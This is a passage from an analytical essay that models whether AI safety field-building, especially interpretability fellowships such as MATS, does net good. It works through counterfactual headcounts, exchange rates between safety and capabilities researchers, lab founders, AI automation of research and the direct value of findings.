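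Departures also matter mainly because safety loses the person. When someone moves from a safety team to pretraining, S1 falls by one and C1 rises by one. At r = 10 and q = 1, the total loss is 1.1 units, of which only 0.1 comes from their pretraining work.

Christiano seems to have had similar priorities. When asked to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future, he thought the most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done a better job on alignment. Speeding up dangerous AI came last on his list of five explanations.

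q could plausibly be above or below 1. Interpretability's quick feedback may help people become good researchers sooner, but its popularity may leave too few people on harder problems. The shortage of supervisors could also lower q, because the quality of beginners' work will drop if interpretability attracts more of them than its mentors can handle, as the forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* warns.

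With r = 10, T in the displacement case reaches zero when q falls to about 0.95. Nobody can measure the value of safety research to within 5%, so people who agree on every headcount could still reasonably disagree about whether T is positive or negative.

The cases also show that the alumni ratio alone is weak evidence of net impact. The MATS commenter compared the ratio of 8 safety roles for every capabilities role with a break-even of 1 to 100, which makes the actual ratio look 800 times better than it needs to be. All four cases have the same 8-to-1 ratio, but in the displacement case interpretability *adds* only five safety researchers for every eight capabilities researchers, so the margin over break-even shrinks from 800 times to about 60. When the displaced people also do less valuable work, there is no margin.

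### When a better ratio still means more harm

Another commenter on Bergal's post defended field-building with a simple calculation. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this a success, even on what they thought was the very pessimistic assumption that half the trainees go into capabilities.

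Adding people improves the ratio when fewer than ten capabilities researchers are added for each safety researcher. With q = 1, T is positive when fewer than r capabilities researchers are added for each safety researcher. Using the ratio as a test therefore assumes that r equals the current ratio, which is 10 in this example, and that assumption may be wrong.

If the programme sends 500 people to each side, the assumed value of r hardly matters, because the programme does good as long as r is above 1. But if it sent 500 people into safety and 4,000 into capabilities, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would still improve, to 9.3 to 1, while the net effect would depend on r. At r = 10 the programme would be worth 100 safety researchers, but at r = 5, the lower end of MATS's 2023 range, it would do as much harm as losing 300. The programme improves the ratio but does net harm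 whenever the number of capabilities researchers it adds per safety researcher is below the current ratio but above r.

The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the programme. Suppose 480 of the 500 new safety researchers would have joined the field anyway, and none of the 500 new capabilities researchers would have. Without the programme, the ratio would have been 10,000 to 1,480, or 6.8 to 1. The programme therefore made the ratio slightly worse, even though the fall from 10 to 7 would have looked like an improvement.

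The ratio is the right test if all that matters is whether AI is made safe before it becomes dangerous. Suppose that building dangerous AI takes 50,000 researcher-years and making it safe takes 6,000. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, dangerous AI arrives after five years, but the safety work takes six. With 500 more people on each side, dangerous AI arrives after about four years and nine months, but the safety work takes only four years, so the outcome is better even though AI advances faster.

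But some preparation takes a certain amount of time however many researchers there are. If a government needs four years and eleven months to set up mandatory tests, it would finish in time in the original race but not in the faster one. Research can also finish too late if each step has to wait for the one before. MATS wrote in 2023 that it was trying to have as much safety research done in parallel as was prudent, and that slower, more careful work made more sense if powerful AI was further off. Someone who thinks most of the remaining safety work can't be hurried should use a lower r than the ratio implies.

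### Who gets charged with founding the laboratories

In the third case, one exceptional leaver changed the sign of the result, and some people think safety field-building has already produced leavers on a much larger scale. In the same 2026 discussion, a commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all exist, in a loose sense, because of efforts to get people working on catastrophic risk. The commenter wasn't sure those foundings should count, but thought that if they do, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

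If the exceptional leaver is worth K median capabilities researchers instead of 100, T becomes 5 − (7 + K)/r. T is then negative when K exceeds 43 at r = 10, or 493 at r = 100. The founder of a leading laboratory might well be worth more than 493 median researchers, in which case T would be negative even at MATS's most favourable exchange rate.

Not every group of 100 includes such a person. If one trainee in 10,000 founds a laboratory and is worth 10,000 median researchers, the average for a group of 100 is 100 median researchers, as in the original case. A survey of a few hundred alumni would almost certainly miss this person. It would find nine or ten people per hundred in routine capabilities jobs, and the harm would seem small.

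Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the AI laboratories should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She thought a world without that movement would be worse off. She expected it to face the risks "more blindly", and she doubted that the laboratories had sped AI up enough for their absence to give it much more time to prepare. Habryka found it plausible, though not obvious, that field-building's total effect was strongly negative if the laboratories were included, but he agreed that the benefits should be counted just as broadly. People worried about AI risk now have a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and others turn to them for guidance on what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

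To count benefits as broadly as costs, the formula must allow for exceptional people on the safety side too. Suppose one of the 80 is worth 100 ordinary safety researchers, perhaps because she starts an organisation that employs many others. T becomes 104 − 107/r, which is positive if r is above about 1.03. So an estimate that includes founders of capabilities laboratories but not founders of safety organisations is bound to look bad. It would be just as misleading to credit a fellowship with every safety organisation its alumni start and ignore what its other alumni build. An estimate should also account for what both kinds of founder would have done anyway.

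The size of these contributions is disputed even for a single product. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post about training models on human feedback, one participant equated ChatGPT with about $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Someone replied that most of that money would have come anyway, because people had badly underestimated language models and would soon have noticed their mistake, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. In a further comment, a participant accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2% to 5%, and guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks.

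If money and people were interchangeable, 2% to 5% of 10,000 capabilities researchers would be 200 to 500 people. Someone responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect would then count as 100 to 250 median researchers. By this crude conversion, it would be unusual but not absurd for one person who leaves to count as 100 median researchers.

People who left the field in the past may be a poor guide to those who leave in the future. Bergal thought that so many people now want to build AI for other reasons that field-building would speed it up much less than it once did. Someone in a separate discussion similarly argued that safety-minded people used to be a large share of the few who took artificial general intelligence seriously, but no longer are. The reply was that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still do more than their share to speed it up, because they work out what comes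 next and then often build it. Others follow the idea once it is respectable, but are worse at seeing the next step.

Interpretability could be only partly to blame. DeepMind and OpenAI both began before it was drawing many people into safety, so their founding is evidence about field-building in general. The exchange is more useful as a warning about where trainees go next. Habryka thought he could predict which field-building would do good and which would do harm. His rough test was whether it puts people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Interpretability programmes that mostly prepare people for jobs at AI labs would do badly on that test, whatever the trainees' first job titles.

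### If AI does more of the research

Chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others, wrote in a joint statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, an estimate that assumes each person will do 40 years of research could be very wrong.

One commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter favored already putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Someone replied that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year, so most training is still worthwhile even if little time is left. Another person expected much more money for safety soon, partly from donors at Anthropic, which would make capable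 people scarcer relative to funding and therefore more valuable.

If automation halved the value of everyone's work, it would halve T without changing its sign. The sign can change only if automation affects some people's work, or some years of it, more than others.

Ruth's career shows why timing matters. Suppose again that she would otherwise have stayed outside AI, so that with q = 1 her T is 3 − 3/r, which is positive if r is above 1. Now suppose human research loses value steadily, so that her six years are worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 of a normal year. Her three safety years add up to 2.4 and her three pretraining years to 0.6, so T is 2.4 − 0.6/r, which is positive if r is above 0.25. The threshold falls because she did her safety work first, when human research was worth more.

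Automation could also make the later years more important. A pretraining group might need a few people to direct thousands of AI agents, and each of them would have far more influence than a researcher has now. If each of Ruth's last three years counts triple, T is 3 − 9/r, which is positive only if r is above 3. Employers told MATS Research that judgement is becoming more valuable, which makes this version at least as plausible as the other. This also suggests that a funder should worry less about how many trainees leave this year than about which ones will be directing research at a laboratory in 2029.

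The exchange rate r may also change. AI can improve quickly at tasks with a clear score, and much capabilities research has one. If AI takes over capabilities research first, an extra human there adds little, while an extra human on safety still helps, so r rises. But the quick, clear experimental results that attract beginners to interpretability could also make it easier to automate than, say, advising a government. The value of interpretability work relative to what it replaces, q, would then fall. If q fell to 0.8 in the displacement case, T would be −11 − 8/r.

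One participant in the discussion thought that most of safety researchers' impact comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and very little from their research. If so, automation is less of a worry, but it matters more whether a year spent tracing circuits is good preparation for explaining AI to officials.

### Adding the direct effects

The total is T plus D, where D is an estimate of interpretability's direct effects in the same units and for the same 100 people. D covers only what others do with the findings of the projects that brought these people in, because T already includes the research these people do later.

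The table uses r = 10 and three invented values for D: clearly positive, close to zero and clearly negative.

| Case | T | Total if D = +20 | Total if D = +1 | Total if D = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion from capabilities | +32 | +52 | +33 | +12 |
| Displacement | +4.2 | +24.2 | +5.2 | −15.8 |
| Displacement with one exceptional leaver | −5.7 | +14.3 | −4.7 | −25.7 |
| Displacement into less valuable work | −3.8 | +16.2 | −2.8 | −23.8 |

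Someone who thinks the findings are worth +20 gets a positive total in every case, so leaving talent out wouldn't have given the wrong sign. That conclusion is fairly robust to other exchange rates. With an exceptional leaver, r would have to fall below about 4.3 for the total to turn negative, which is just under the lowest value MATS has suggested.

If the direct estimate is near zero, however, two of the four totals turn negative. With an exceptional leaver, the total is negative unless r exceeds about 18, so someone who believes the MATS commenter's 100 and someone who believes 10 would disagree about the sign. When displaced people do less valuable work, the total is negative whatever the value of r, so the two would do better to debate q.

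A critic who thinks interpretability's findings do 20 units of harm would have to change their mind only in the diversion case. There, T is above 30 at any exchange rate because so many people would otherwise have worked outside safety. In the plain displacement case, T is at most 5 even if the added capabilities researchers do no harm, so it could not offset that harm from the findings.

Evidence about S0 would change this critic's mind. With r = 10, q = 1 and C0 = 2, at least 21 of the 80 people would have to be in safety only because of interpretability, compared with five in the displacement case. Comparing about 100 people on each side of a fellowship's cut-off could distinguish 21 from five. It would reveal much less about q, because a record of where people work doesn't show whether they are working on the right problem.
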